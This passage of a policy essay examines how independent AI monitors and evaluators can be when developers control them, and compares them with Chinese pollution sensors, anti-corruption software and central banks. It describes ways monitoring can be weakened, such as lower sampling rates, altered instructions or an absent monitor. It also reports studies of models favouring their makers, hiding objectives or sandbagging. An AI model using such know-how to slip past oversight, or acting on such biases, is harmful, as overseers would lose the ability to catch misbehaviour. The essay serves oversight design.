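### Keeping the secrets safe

Giving evaluators deeper access creates dangers. Someone who stole an evaluator's login could copy a model, remove its safeguards or insert a hidden flaw. Having evaluators work on site reduces this risk because developers don't have to open sensitive systems to outside networks. Developers can also require evaluators to use company computers, limit what evaluators can open, record their activity and forbid them to take copies away. Vetting evaluators and making them wait before joining a competitor would reduce the risk that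 they take ideas with them.

The same precautions can let a developer watch its evaluators. If the evaluators keep their notes on a company laptop and the company logs every file they open, managers may learn what the evaluators suspect before they have finished investigating. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, the bank must give the inspectors a secure, lockable office and read-only access to its systems. An AI developer could do the same, and a neutral third party could hold the evaluators' notes and the logs of their activity. The third party would release the logs to the developer only if there were signs of a leak.

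## When the monitor is itself an AI model

The investigators of the Hugging Face incident had AI agents do much of their reading because there was too much for three people. Developers have the same problem every day because their agents produce far more text and code than employees can read, so they use one model to monitor the others. A monitoring model can't be swayed by a job offer or a consulting contract from the company it watches. But a creator has more control over a model than a president has over the head of an agency, because the creator shapes how the monitor behaves and also decides whether to keep it.

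### The levers in technical form

| Control over an official | Equivalent for a monitoring model |
|---|---|
| Appointment | Choosing the model and how to train it |
| Dismissal | Retraining it, replacing it or switching it off |
| Budget | Computing power, which limits how much of the agents' work it reads |
| Access | The records it receives, such as outputs, written reasoning or internal activity |
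| Mandate | Its written instructions |
| Final word | The alarm threshold, and who decides what happens after an alarm |

An AI monitor differs most from a central bank governor in how easily it can be replaced. A government has to remove a governor in public, and the successor may turn out to be independent-minded, whereas a developer can retrain its monitor overnight without changing its name. A monitor also has no term of office, though a developer could create something similar by promising to keep one version in place for six months.

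Anthropic controls its own monitors. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), a post of December 3, describes tools that translate a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, into ordinary text. Such tools are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. Anthropic wants them because a monitor that reads only outputs and written reasoning may catch less as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider the new tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

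Anthropic trains the monitored models, builds the tools that read them, pays for the computing power, writes the instructions and receives the alarms. As far as outsiders know, nobody else can veto changes to any of this.

Outsiders have a partial view of this monitoring. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information about how they monitor AI inside their companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how well the company can oversee its agents and step in, and Anthropic plans to have embedded evaluators monitor such figures. These evaluators could report that Anthropic had weakened a monitor, but they couldn't prevent the company from doing so.

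A creator can also weaken oversight without changing the monitor, by having it read fewer of the agent's actions. Suppose a monitor reads a random 10% of actions, and an episode of misbehaviour runs over 20 actions, any one of which would raise an alarm if read. The chance that the monitor reads at least one of them is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the developer saves money by having the monitor read only 2% of actions, the chance falls to about 33%. The monitor's model and instructions are the same in both cases, so an audit of the monitor would find nothing wrong.

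Outsiders need to know whether a monitor is running before they ask whether it is impartial. OpenAI's monitor was not running during the Hugging Face incident in July 2026. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's own report on the incident, in which OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Nobody can test that estimate now.

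### Whether models share their makers' views

If a model picks up its maker's outlook in training, the maker may not need any of the other means of influence. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, looked for such an outlook without asking models for their opinions. They had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in each of the United Nations' six official languages that the model supported. In a new conversation, each model then rated how the writer of each of its descriptions seemed to feel about the person, from "very negative" to "very positive".

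Chinese models working in Chinese described Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders more favourably than American models working in English did. The American models described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured figures associated with equality and sustainability, while xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty.

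The study's title is stronger than its evidence. The results varied with the language of the question as well as the model's origin, and Buyl and colleagues did not try to establish causes. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were also close to xAI's, although the three companies' leaders have little in common politically. Other evidence does point to developers' choices. Researchers compared seven open-weight models before and after *post-training*, the stage in which a developer shapes how a model answers, and found that six had shifted towards the position associated with their developer's country or region.

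A monitor's treatment of its own maker matters more than its opinion of Soviet leaders, which probably has little effect on how it reads computer logs. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested this treatment in a preregistered study. The study had 21 models from seven AI companies discuss 206 damaging news stories about those companies, using 25 different prompts. It measured whether each company's models were kinder about that company's scandals than about other companies'.

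Finke and Casper found that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI favoured their own makers, a result very unlikely to be due to chance. They found no evidence of this for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. On a scale where 1 would mean that a model always favoured its maker and never favoured any other company, xAI's models scored 0.15. A bias of this size is hard to spot in one conversation, and Finke and Casper needed a large statistical test to show it. They used a Google model to pick out the most damaging stories, so the test itself relied on a model made by one of the companies.

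*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested models with a question from a user who is thinking of investing in an AI company and asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. Their answers often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that it had affected the estimate. OpenAI's models showed no bias on this question, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. The two studies agree about Anthropic but not about OpenAI, which suggests that the bias depends a lot on the task. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests by trying them on Claude first, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to Claude.

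Another of their tests is closer to monitoring. They gave coding agents a spreadsheet of answers to grade. One model had written all the answers, but labels attributed them to different models. Anthropic's Claude Code gave higher marks to answers labelled as Claude's than to those labelled as GPT-4o's, and OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two datasets. The agents mostly gave no sign that the labels had influenced their marks. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

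Many of these biases were small, and none of the tests involved high stakes. But a small bias can matter near an alarm threshold. If a monitor rates suspicion from 0 to 100 and raises the alarm at 80, a leniency of five points means that a case that deserves 83 scores 78 and raises no alarm.

Some of the bias may come from a model's instructions rather than its training. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers added one line to a model's instructions telling it, truly or falsely, which model it was. The models then associated good things more strongly with the company that matched that identity. A developer might therefore reduce a monitor's bias by not telling it who made it and by removing the names of the models it watches. This would be easy to do, but the developer could also reverse it without telling anyone.

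### Judges that favour models like themselves

Hiding the names may not be enough, because a monitor can also be lenient towards a model that makes the same mistakes as it does. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether 39 models had answered questions correctly. They used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure each model's actual accuracy and how far its mistakes overlapped with the judge's.

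Models that more closely resembled the judge received higher scores, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models resemble accurate judges and also deserve higher scores. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, but all remained statistically significant. In one example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%. On the multiple-choice questions, however, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

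This can happen without favouritism, because a judge with a false belief will mark an answer containing the same belief as correct, whoever wrote it. A monitor could similarly accept a bad justification because it would have given the same one. However, the judges in this study were open models from 2024, and they were marking knowledge questions, which is a very different task from spotting sabotage.

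Earlier studies that Goel and colleagues cite found that models acting as judges also favour their own output. A monitor with this bias might be too lenient towards agents that run on the same model.

A monitor can also notice a problem and then approve the decision anyway. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes 150 borderline cases in which one model made a decision, such as approving a purchase, and another audited it. When the first model could reply to the auditor's objections, the auditor switched to approval without any new evidence in 12% of cases. A reminder to rely on evidence reduced this to 4%. When the first model could not reply, the auditor wrongly approved none of 25 cases, but that is a small sample. An auditor with a true error rate of 11% would make no errors in 25 cases about one time in 20.

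The experiment suggests a simple rule that the auditor may drop an objection only if the other side supplies new evidence, or if it explains why the objection no longer matters. The rule would have a drawback, since a good explanation of old evidence is sometimes a sound reason to change one's mind.

### How xAI changed Grok in 2025

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, is a well-documented case of an owner altering a model already in use. In February 2025, users found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's head of engineering, confirmed the change but said an employee had made it without asking, and xAI reversed it.

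In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. The company promised to publish the instructions, review employees' changes to them and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

In early July, xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Within days, Grok was posting antisemitic messages and praising Hitler. xAI removed the instruction, and later blamed an update that had been live for 16 hours. It said the update was to code that fed the bot, separate from the underlying language model.

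The same month, users noticed that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions about Israel and Gaza. Its published instructions didn't tell it to do this. xAI said the model reasoned that it had no opinion of its own but was xAI's product, so it looked up what xAI or Musk had said. xAI changed the instructions again. Finke and Casper later showed Grok 4.3 a blog post about this and asked how a reader should change their dealings with xAI. Its answer was "No changes needed." They picked this example because it was unusually favourable to xAI, so it isn't typical.

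If xAI's explanations are right, better internal controls could have prevented the February and May changes. They would have done little to prevent the July problems, because the company itself made those changes. Publishing the instructions didn't prevent the July problems either, though it helped outsiders see that the instructions hadn't caused the searches for Musk's views.

Outsiders noticed each of these changes quickly because anyone on X could read Grok's answers. The public can't see the output of a monitor inside a company. If someone told the monitor to ignore a certain kind of evidence, it would stop raising alarms, just as it would if the agents it watches were behaving well.

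### What outsiders could verify

Outsiders would first want to know whether the monitor has a hidden objective. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that had the model's weights (the numbers that define a trained model) and its training data found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model questions, and failed to find it. Outside auditors often have the same limited access as the fourth team.

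Later results are mixed. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reported in January 2026 that the company's pre-release audits can catch a model trained to sabotage Anthropic openly. But *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, found that auditors could not reliably tell models that were hiding their abilities from honest ones. Finding a hidden objective is strong evidence against the monitor, but a clean audit shows only that these auditors didn't find one with the tools and access they had. In all three tests, the auditors' colleagues had also built the models for the purpose, whereas a developer with something to hide might give auditors much less help.

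Bias towards a maker is easier to test for in an AI model than in a human inspector, because auditors can give the model the same case twice and change only the developer's name, whereas a human would remember the first version. An outside body could hold a secret set of incident records, attribute them to one developer's agents and then to another's, and compare the alarms the monitor raises. This would measure favouritism on cases like those in the test, but it would miss a blind spot that applied equally to every company.

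Developers can also publish a monitor's instructions. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) examines a US executive order on "woke AI" and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, both of which treat a model's standing instructions as something governments can oversee. It also reviews 287 research papers and finds conflicting claims about how reliably models follow such instructions. Publication shows only what the developer says it told the monitor to do, not whether the monitor does it or whether the instructions have since changed. A detailed list of what a monitor looks for could also help someone avoid it, so it may be better to give the full text only to an oversight body.

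A third party could keep a copy of the monitor's weights. At a minimum, this custodian would store each version and record when the developer replaced it. Under a stricter arrangement, the developer would need the custodian's agreement for any change. Custody could prove that the version on file is the one auditors examined. Someone else could also run the stored copy on old records and compare its alarms with those the developer reported. Custody would not show that the auditors had been right about the monitor, and a custodian that could refuse any change might keep a faulty monitor in place.

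The developer might still be running a different model on its own machines, which cryptography could help detect. A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Some processors can sign a statement giving the hash of the software they have loaded, a technique called *remote attestation*. Apple uses it on servers that handle some AI requests from iPhones. A phone will send data only to a server that can show it is running software Apple has publicly logged. If a developer's machines did the same for the monitor, an outside body could check the signed hash against the hash of the copy in custody.

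Another technique, the *zero-knowledge proof*, can show mathematically that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the weights. Producing one takes far more computing power than running the model. Attestation requires less computing power than a proof, but it depends on the chip's maker and on hardware that the developer owns and can physically access.

Either method could prove that a certain model processed a certain record, but not that the model was impartial, that the records were complete, or that anyone acted on an alarm. Like a sealed pollution sensor, the monitor can measure only what reaches it. Attestation would still have been useful in July 2026. If OpenAI's monitor had been sending an outside body a signed statement every hour, the monitor's absence would have been obvious.

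### Monitors from several makers

A developer could reduce the effect of one maker's bias by using monitors from several. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, recommend a similar policy for evaluators, who should have different incentives so that they are harder to capture. With AI monitors, the benefit depends on how much their mistakes overlap. Goel and colleagues build their measure of this on a simpler one:

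k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

c_obs is the share of cases in which two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share we would expect if their mistakes were unrelated. A k of 0 means that they agree no more than chance, and a k of 1 means that they are always right or wrong together. Goel and colleagues' version also accounts for how confident the models are and whether they give the same wrong answer.

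Suppose two monitors each catch 90% of dangerous episodes. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would catch 81% and both would miss 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they instead agree on 92%, then k is 0.10/0.18, or about 0.56, and both miss 6%. Adding the second monitor still reduces the share of missed episodes from 10% to 6%, but a developer that assumed the monitors were independent would report 1%.

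Models from different companies may overlap this much or more. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. If this trend has continued, buying monitors from different companies will bring less variety as models improve. It would be better to measure the overlap on realistic monitoring cases and choose the pair that overlaps least, even if the second monitor is slightly less accurate.

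A second monitor also raises more false alarms, and employees have to investigate each one. It creates a confidentiality problem, since no developer wants to send its agents' records to a rival's servers. An open-weight model avoids this because the developer can run it on its own machines. But the developer would then control the second monitor's computing power and instructions, so an outside body would have to check those as well.

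### Separate monitors and inside knowledge

Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, argues that checks like these cannot fix oversight that belongs to the company being overseen. Sawaf compares it to a football team refereeing its own match, which doesn't count as refereeing however well it is done. Sawaf accepts that serious oversight requires seeing inside the model, which only the developer can do at present. Sawaf therefore proposes a separate layer, outside the developer's control, that would connect to the AI system while it runs and judge what it does. Outside authorities could inspect the layer's decisions.

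The case for the developer's own monitor has grown stronger as models have changed. Reading activations requires the model's weights and probably a good deal of knowledge about how the developer trained it, and the tools have to be adapted for each new model. An outside monitor that sees only text would rely on the evidence that Lindsey expects to become less informative. A developer also has good reasons to want a monitor that works, because an agent that steals credentials or corrupts research harms the developer first.

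Sawaf's comparison with a referee therefore seems too strict. Companies pay their internal auditors, who still catch embezzlers because the owners want them caught. The developer's interests diverge from the public's mainly after an alarm, when the misbehaving agent runs on a model that is about to be released. The developer may then prefer to dismiss the alarm as false, raise the threshold for alarms or say nothing.

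This suggests dividing the work. The developer could build and update the monitor, since it knows the model best. An outside body could receive every alarm at the same time as the developer, keep old versions of the monitor and run the name-swapping tests. The developer could then no longer bury an alarm. It could still train a monitor that never raised certain alarms, and the outside body would have only its own tests and a second monitor to catch that.

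Sawaf's proposal would protect better against such training if someone other than the developer could build a good enough monitor. Someone would still have to pay for the separate layer, train it and decide when to replace it. If a government did this, the layer would be independent of the developer, but a minister would have the powers that Anthropic has now.

Both arrangements also assume that people can understand the monitor they are inspecting. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six ways of governing AI, from rules on sentencing software to developers' voluntary commitments. Rost argues that disclosure solves much of the problem when the obstacle is a trade secret, but helps much less once the AI system takes part in its own oversight. The ratings are one person's judgement, and Rost offers the pattern as a hypothesis. But developers are moving towards AI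 systems that take part in their own oversight, since Anthropic reports that AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors. If Claude writes much of the code for the monitor that watches Claude, an inspector will need to know whether the code's reviewer was a person, another copy of Claude or a model that makes different mistakes.

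## What happened when software replaced human inspectors

Governments replaced some of their inspectors with sensors and software well before AI developers began using models to monitor models, partly because they hoped machines would be harder to influence. In China, automatic air-pollution monitors made false reporting much harder, though researchers have since found signs that cities and companies adapted. Anti-corruption software in China and Albania has a weaker record, and there is much less evidence about it.

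### China's air monitors

Until about 2012, environmental bureaus in Chinese cities collected air-quality readings and sent them to the central government, which did not validate them. City leaders' chances of promotion depended partly on pollution levels, so they wanted low numbers. A bureau could leave out the dirtiest hours or write down a lower figure.

In 2008, the US embassy in Beijing began posting hourly air quality readings from its own monitor. These were typically higher than the official figures, which people began to doubt. The government revised its standards in 2012 and then automated its monitoring stations in stages. Readings went to the central government in real time and appeared every hour on public websites and phone apps. If readings from nearby stations were inconsistent, the system raised an alert.

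In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared pollution readings before and after 654 stations in 123 cities switched to automatic reporting. The switch itself wouldn't make the air dirtier, so a sudden jump in the readings suggests that the earlier ones were too low. Reported PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across) jumped by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average reading after automation.

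Several checks support their explanation.

- The instruments for measuring PM10 were the same before and after the switch.
- Satellite measurements of haze showed no jump, and neither did monitors at US consulates in five cities.
- Reported sulphur dioxide did not rise significantly, and nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6%. These gases rarely determined the pollution index that the central government used to judge cities, so bureaus had less reason to understate them.
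- Some cities might have chosen a convenient date for the switch, but the jump was even larger, at 57 micrograms, in the 84 cities that switched on the government's deadline.

The size of the jump is less certain than its existence. Greenstone and colleagues estimated it separately for 74 cities and found an average of 29 micrograms, or 17 when they gave more weight to the more precise estimates. The jump was statistically significant in 33 of them. Under-reporting tended to be worse in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air, but had no clear link with the share of local officials convicted of corruption. This suggests that pressure to meet a target mattered more than whether officials were generally dishonest.

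Accurate readings also seem to have led to action. Axbard and Deng found in *Informed Enforcement* that real-time monitors led officials to penalise more local polluters and reduced pollution overall. These effects came mainly from officials with performance incentives. But even with accurate data, regulators didn't do everything they could. Dialogue Earth's *People power* describes an experiment in which volunteers complained to Chinese regulators about violations already visible in open data. Companies broke the rules less often when the volunteers complained on social media.

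### Power plants that measured themselves

Many Chinese power plants measure the gases in their chimneys with their own sensors. From the end of 2013, more than 14,000 industrial firms had to upload such readings every hour to public websites. In July 2014, the limit on sulphur dioxide fell from 400 milligrams per cubic metre to 200 in most regions, and to 50 in the most polluted and populous ones.

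*Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared the plants' readings with satellite measurements of sulphur dioxide within 35 kilometres of them. The comparison used 35 plants with few other power plants nearby.

| | Most regions | Strictest regions |
|---|---|---|
| New limit | 200 | 50 |
| Change in the plants' own readings | −33% | −51% |
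| Change in the satellite measurements | −21% | No change |

(The percentages are on a logarithmic scale, so the fall of 51% is about 40% in ordinary terms.)

In most regions, the satellite showed about two-thirds of the fall that the plants reported. At that ratio, it should have shown a fall of roughly 33% in the strictest regions, but it showed none, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. The fall that plants reported in those regions also has a wide margin of error because it comes from few plants.

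Karplus and colleagues call manipulation plausible but don't claim to have proved it. In the strictest regions, plants that stopped reporting for a few weeks often came back with much better figures. Penalties for falsifying data had historically been lower than penalties for breaking the limit, so a plant that expected to be caught either way could save money by reporting false figures. Plants may instead have moved production to boilers without sensors, in which case every published reading would be true but the total would still be misleading.

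Many plants did report that they were breaking the rules. In the strictest regions, about half of the hourly readings after the deadline were above the new limit.

### How cities regained influence

After automation, city bureaus still maintained the city stations and could interfere with the air that reached the sensors. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) describes how officials sprayed water near stations to lower the readings. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. They sometimes took it out when the readings became too low, then put it back when pollution rose.

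The environment ministry responded with a reform somewhat like Gujarat's. In 2016, it transferred the stations from the cities to six private firms, which it chose and paid itself. It gave each firm stations in several provinces, partly to make close ties with local officials less likely.

But the ministry did not stop cities from giving the firms other work. All six were major suppliers of monitoring equipment, and cities bought equipment and services for their own additional stations. Fisman and colleagues looked at pairs of cities and firms that did business at some point between 2015 and 2018. After the reform, the chance of a contract in a given quarter rose by about 17 percentage points more if the firm ran that city's stations than if it didn't. In 2015, the chance averaged 12.5%.

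After a city signed such a contract, its stations reported 3.3–5% less pollution, while satellite estimates showed no change. Penalties for air pollution shifted away from companies within 15 kilometres of a station and towards companies 30–45 kilometres away, whose smoke was unlikely to affect the readings. The increase in contracts came mainly from cities whose Communist Party secretary was young enough to hope for another promotion.

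Fisman and colleagues have no record of an explicit deal. Cities also chose when to sign contracts, so other differences between cities could explain part of the result. A firm might also win more work because local officials had got to know it, but familiarity would not explain why reported pollution fell while the satellite estimates stayed the same.

The cities seem to have regained only a small part of their earlier influence, since a change of 3.3–5% is much less than the 35% jump that followed automation. Even so, it may have affected the air people breathed. By a rough calculation, the more polluted cities that signed these contracts missed an improvement about as large as the one Axbard and Deng attribute to real-time monitoring.

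Fisman and colleagues suggest that the ministry could have restricted such contracts, although this might have put some firms off bidding. Tirole's theory would predict the problem, because a city that can't pay its inspector directly can still give it other business. Accenture's other business with Anthropic creates a similar conflict of interest.

### Zero Trust

The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party's disciplinary bodies developed software, nicknamed "Zero Trust" by its researchers, to monitor officials. According to Chen's 2019 *South China Morning Post* report, *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off*, it could search more than 150 protected databases and map officials' relationships. It looked for signs such as a sudden rise in savings or a relative bidding for a government contract. If it estimated a high enough chance of corruption,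 it alerted the authorities, and disciplinary officials checked the result.

The trial covered only 30 counties and cities, about 1% of the country's administrative area. It caught 8,721 officials from 2012 onwards, most of whom kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. China disciplined more than 1.4 million officials and party members over roughly the same period, so the trial's share was about 0.6%. These figures don't show that the software found more corruption than ordinary investigators would have.

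At least three local governments, in Mayang, Huaihua and Li, had stopped using the system by the time of the report. A disciplinary official in Ningxiang, which still used it, said his agency was under "enormous pressure".

Corrupt officials may have dropped the system because it was catching them. But Chen's account relies on people who built or used it, several of them anonymous, and the local governments did not respond to requests for comment. Those governments may have had legitimate reasons for dropping it, since no law authorised a computer to search such sensitive databases and the software was poor at explaining why it suspected someone.

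The officials being monitored had a lot of control over the trial. The organisers had picked poor, remote places to avoid provoking powerful officials, and local governments could withdraw. Officials also held much of the data. A disciplinary official in Xiushui said nobody had been willing to provide it, though they usually complied "with a bit of pressure".

China's central leadership has since promoted similar tools. Yang (2026), in *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft*, reports that the party's top anti-corruption body is expanding its use of big data and AI. The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* describes a case in Zhejiang province, where investigators detained an administrator of state assets in January 2025 after AI flagged several tenders, and found that he had taken bribes from bidders. But the state broadcaster selected this case to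 publicise, so it is little evidence of how often the software is wrong or whether it ever flags people the leadership wants to protect.

### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would become a minister responsible for public procurement. Diella was supposed to prevent corruption in government tenders. It had begun as a chatbot, which Albania's National Agency for Information Society built with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026).

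Prosecutors later began investigating the agency and its leaders. Gazeta Telegraf's *Pengmarrje dhe ryshfete në kuti vere/ Media evropiane* relays findings on the case by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists. 24 ore's *OCCRP* says the investigation concerns rigged tenders and cooperation with a criminal group. The investigation was still under way in September 2026, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

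These are still allegations. Even if prosecutors prove that the agency rigged tenders, that would not show that anyone tampered with Diella or used it to steer a contract. The journalist Sula (2026) goes further in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calling Diella a smokescreen for a plan to embezzle money, but this is an accusation and not a court's finding.

The government has kept Diella. 24 ore's *Më pak burokraci* reports that in November 2026 it released a video in which Diella presented a new centralised procurement system. 24 ore's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje* reports that Rama told a forum in Paris the same month that Albania was aiming for procurement carried out entirely by AI, so people were presumably still making at least some of the decisions.

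The arrangement would be weak even if prosecutors cleared everyone at the agency. In *Albania’s AI Turn*, Hasanaliaj (2026) asks who is in charge when algorithms shape government decisions. Calling the software a minister makes it harder to see who is in charge. A human minister can refuse an improper request or resign in protest, but whoever maintains Diella can change how it assesses bids, just as an AI developer can retrain its own monitor.

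### Who controlled the machines

| System | Where the data went | Who maintained it | Who could switch it off | Did a higher authority want the truth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City air stations before automation | To the city bureau, then the central government | City bureau | City bureau | Not enough to check the readings |
| Automated air stations | To the central government and the public in real time | City bureau, then firms chosen by the ministry | Central government | Yes |
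| Power plants' sensors | To public provincial websites | The plant | The plant, at the risk of a penalty | Partly, but penalties for false data were low |
| Zero Trust | To disciplinary bodies | Researchers and disciplinary officials | Local governments | Not enough to keep it running everywhere |
| Diella | Not clear from public reports | A state agency | The government | Unclear |

Automation worked best when readings bypassed the people who had a reason to change them and went straight to someone who wanted accurate figures. The air stations became more independent of city governments by depending on the central government, which could also punish or promote city leaders. This arrangement would not protect a reading that the central government wanted to hide.

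The central government's interest in the truth may not last, either. It had accepted unchecked readings for years before the US embassy's figures raised public doubts. In 2024, China's government procurement database restricted public access to contracts from the previous three years. Fisman and colleagues collected their data before the change, but anyone trying to repeat their study from the public database today would no longer find the contracts.

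Satellites were just as important, because they gave researchers a measurement that no Chinese city, company or ministry controlled. AI oversight has no real equivalent, because the developer usually holds the only records of what its models do internally. Sending a monitor's alarms straight to an outside body would copy the most successful part of China's reform. But a developer could still run some agents outside the monitor, much as a power plant could use a boiler without a sensor.

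The outside body would also have to want to hear bad news. A government that relies on AI companies for economic growth may be more like China's cities than its environment ministry. City leaders had to deliver both growth and clean air, and they sometimes changed the readings because that was easier than achieving both.

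## Measuring whether an overseer is independent in practice

Because independence can't be measured directly, economists count events that political pressure tends to cause, such as central bank governors losing their jobs early or courts losing part of their budget. The same approach could work for AI overseers, but most of them are too new for the counts to be strong evidence, and their disputes with developers usually stay private. Meta's Oversight Board has been ruling on the company's decisions since 2021. Its record suggests that it criticises Meta freely, but that its influence is limited and its future depends on Meta.

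### How often governors lose their jobs

Cukierman and colleagues scored central banks' charters and also counted how often each bank changed its governor. The *turnover rate* is the average number of changes a year, so eight changes in 40 years is a rate of 0.20, or an average tenure of five years. A government that often replaces the governor has many chances to pick someone obedient, and a governor who expects to be gone in a year has little reason to resist.

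A central bank's independence may decline seriously when its governor changes more often than a threshold somewhere between 0.20 and 0.25 times a year, or once every four to five years. In most countries, elections are four or more years apart, so governors who are replaced more often than that threshold typically serve for less time than the government.

Between 1950 and 1989, the average number of central bank governor changes per year ranged from 0.03 in Iceland, which changed its governor once in 29 years, to 0.93 in Argentina, where governors lasted about 13 months. Argentine law set a four-year term, but by a tradition that did not appear in the bank's charter, every governor offered to resign whenever the government or even just the finance minister changed.

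Across all the countries, turnover had almost no correlation with the legal index. The governor's legal term length and the decade together explained only about 7% of the variation in turnover.

A high turnover rate is easier to interpret than a low one, because a governor who does whatever the government wants may keep the job for decades. Cukierman and colleagues suspect this explains the very low rates in Iceland, Denmark, Norway and the United Kingdom. Iceland did not change its governor in the 1980s, when its inflation averaged more than 30%.

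The rate also counts every departure equally, whether a governor retires or is forced out by a new president. Cukierman and colleagues expected changes at the bank to be a worse sign if they came during or soon after a change of government, but they left testing this to later work.

### Asking the specialists

They also sent a questionnaire to monetary policy specialists at central banks and got enough answers to score 23 countries. It covered some of the same subjects as the legal index but asked what happened in practice. The largest weights, 0.20 each, went to how tight the limits on lending to the government were and whether the bank had to provide subsidised credit. Other questions covered who set the bank's budget, who won its disputes with the government, and whether its governors took and left office at the same time as the politicians.

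The three measures often disagree about the same bank.

| Country, 1980s | Legal index | Questionnaire | Turnover rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Italy | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Belgium | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Peru | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Ethiopia | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

Ethiopia's central bank looks fairly independent by law and very independent by turnover, but it had the lowest questionnaire score of all. Italy's looks only weakly independent by law but strongly independent in practice. The legal index and the questionnaire scores were somewhat correlated in industrial countries (0.33) and hardly at all in developing ones.

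An obvious weakness of the questionnaire is that central bank specialists were judging central banks, and Cukierman and colleagues did not choose them at random. But a questionnaire can reveal pressure that leaves no public record. AI evaluators could be asked anonymously whether a developer had ever pressed them to soften a conclusion, or whether they had dropped a test because they expected the developer to refuse it. Evaluators who would never complain publicly about a developer might answer honestly, although keeping them anonymous would be hard in so small a field.

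### Regulators and courts

For regulators, the law seems to be a better guide. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, studied regulatory agencies in Western Europe, using data on the appointment of their chief executives as a proxy for actual independence. Agencies with more legal independence were also more independent in practice. The rule of law and the number of *veto players* (people or bodies that must agree before policy can change) also mattered.

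This conflicts less with the central bank results than it seems, because Western European governments mostly obey their own laws, and Cukierman and colleagues also found that the law mattered more in rich countries. But even there, according to *The independence of regulatory authorities*, statutes shape an agency's autonomy without fully determining it.

Courts are a harder case, because governments in many countries promise judges far more independence than they deliver. Voigt, Gutmann and Feld (2014), in *Economic Growth and Judicial Independence, a Dozen Years On*, updated Feld and Voigt's 2003 measure. They asked experts in each country for facts about its highest court between 1970 and 2010, and scored eight features from 0 to 1.

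- Three concern judges' time in office: how long they served on average (20 years or more scores 1), whether this matched the legal term, and whether anyone had removed a judge early.
- Two concern money: whether judges' real incomes held up, and what happened to the court's budget.
- Two concern interference with the court itself: whether the number of judges changed, which can let a government add friendly ones, and whether the legal rules for the court changed.
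- The last is whether other branches of government carried out the court's decisions.

The correlation between this measure of courts' actual independence and their legal independence was −0.01. Actual independence was significantly related to economic growth between 1990 and 2008, but legal independence was not. An improvement of one standard deviation in actual independence went with growth about 0.3 percentage points higher each year. This doesn't prove that independent courts caused the growth, since a government that leaves judges alone probably governs well in other ways.

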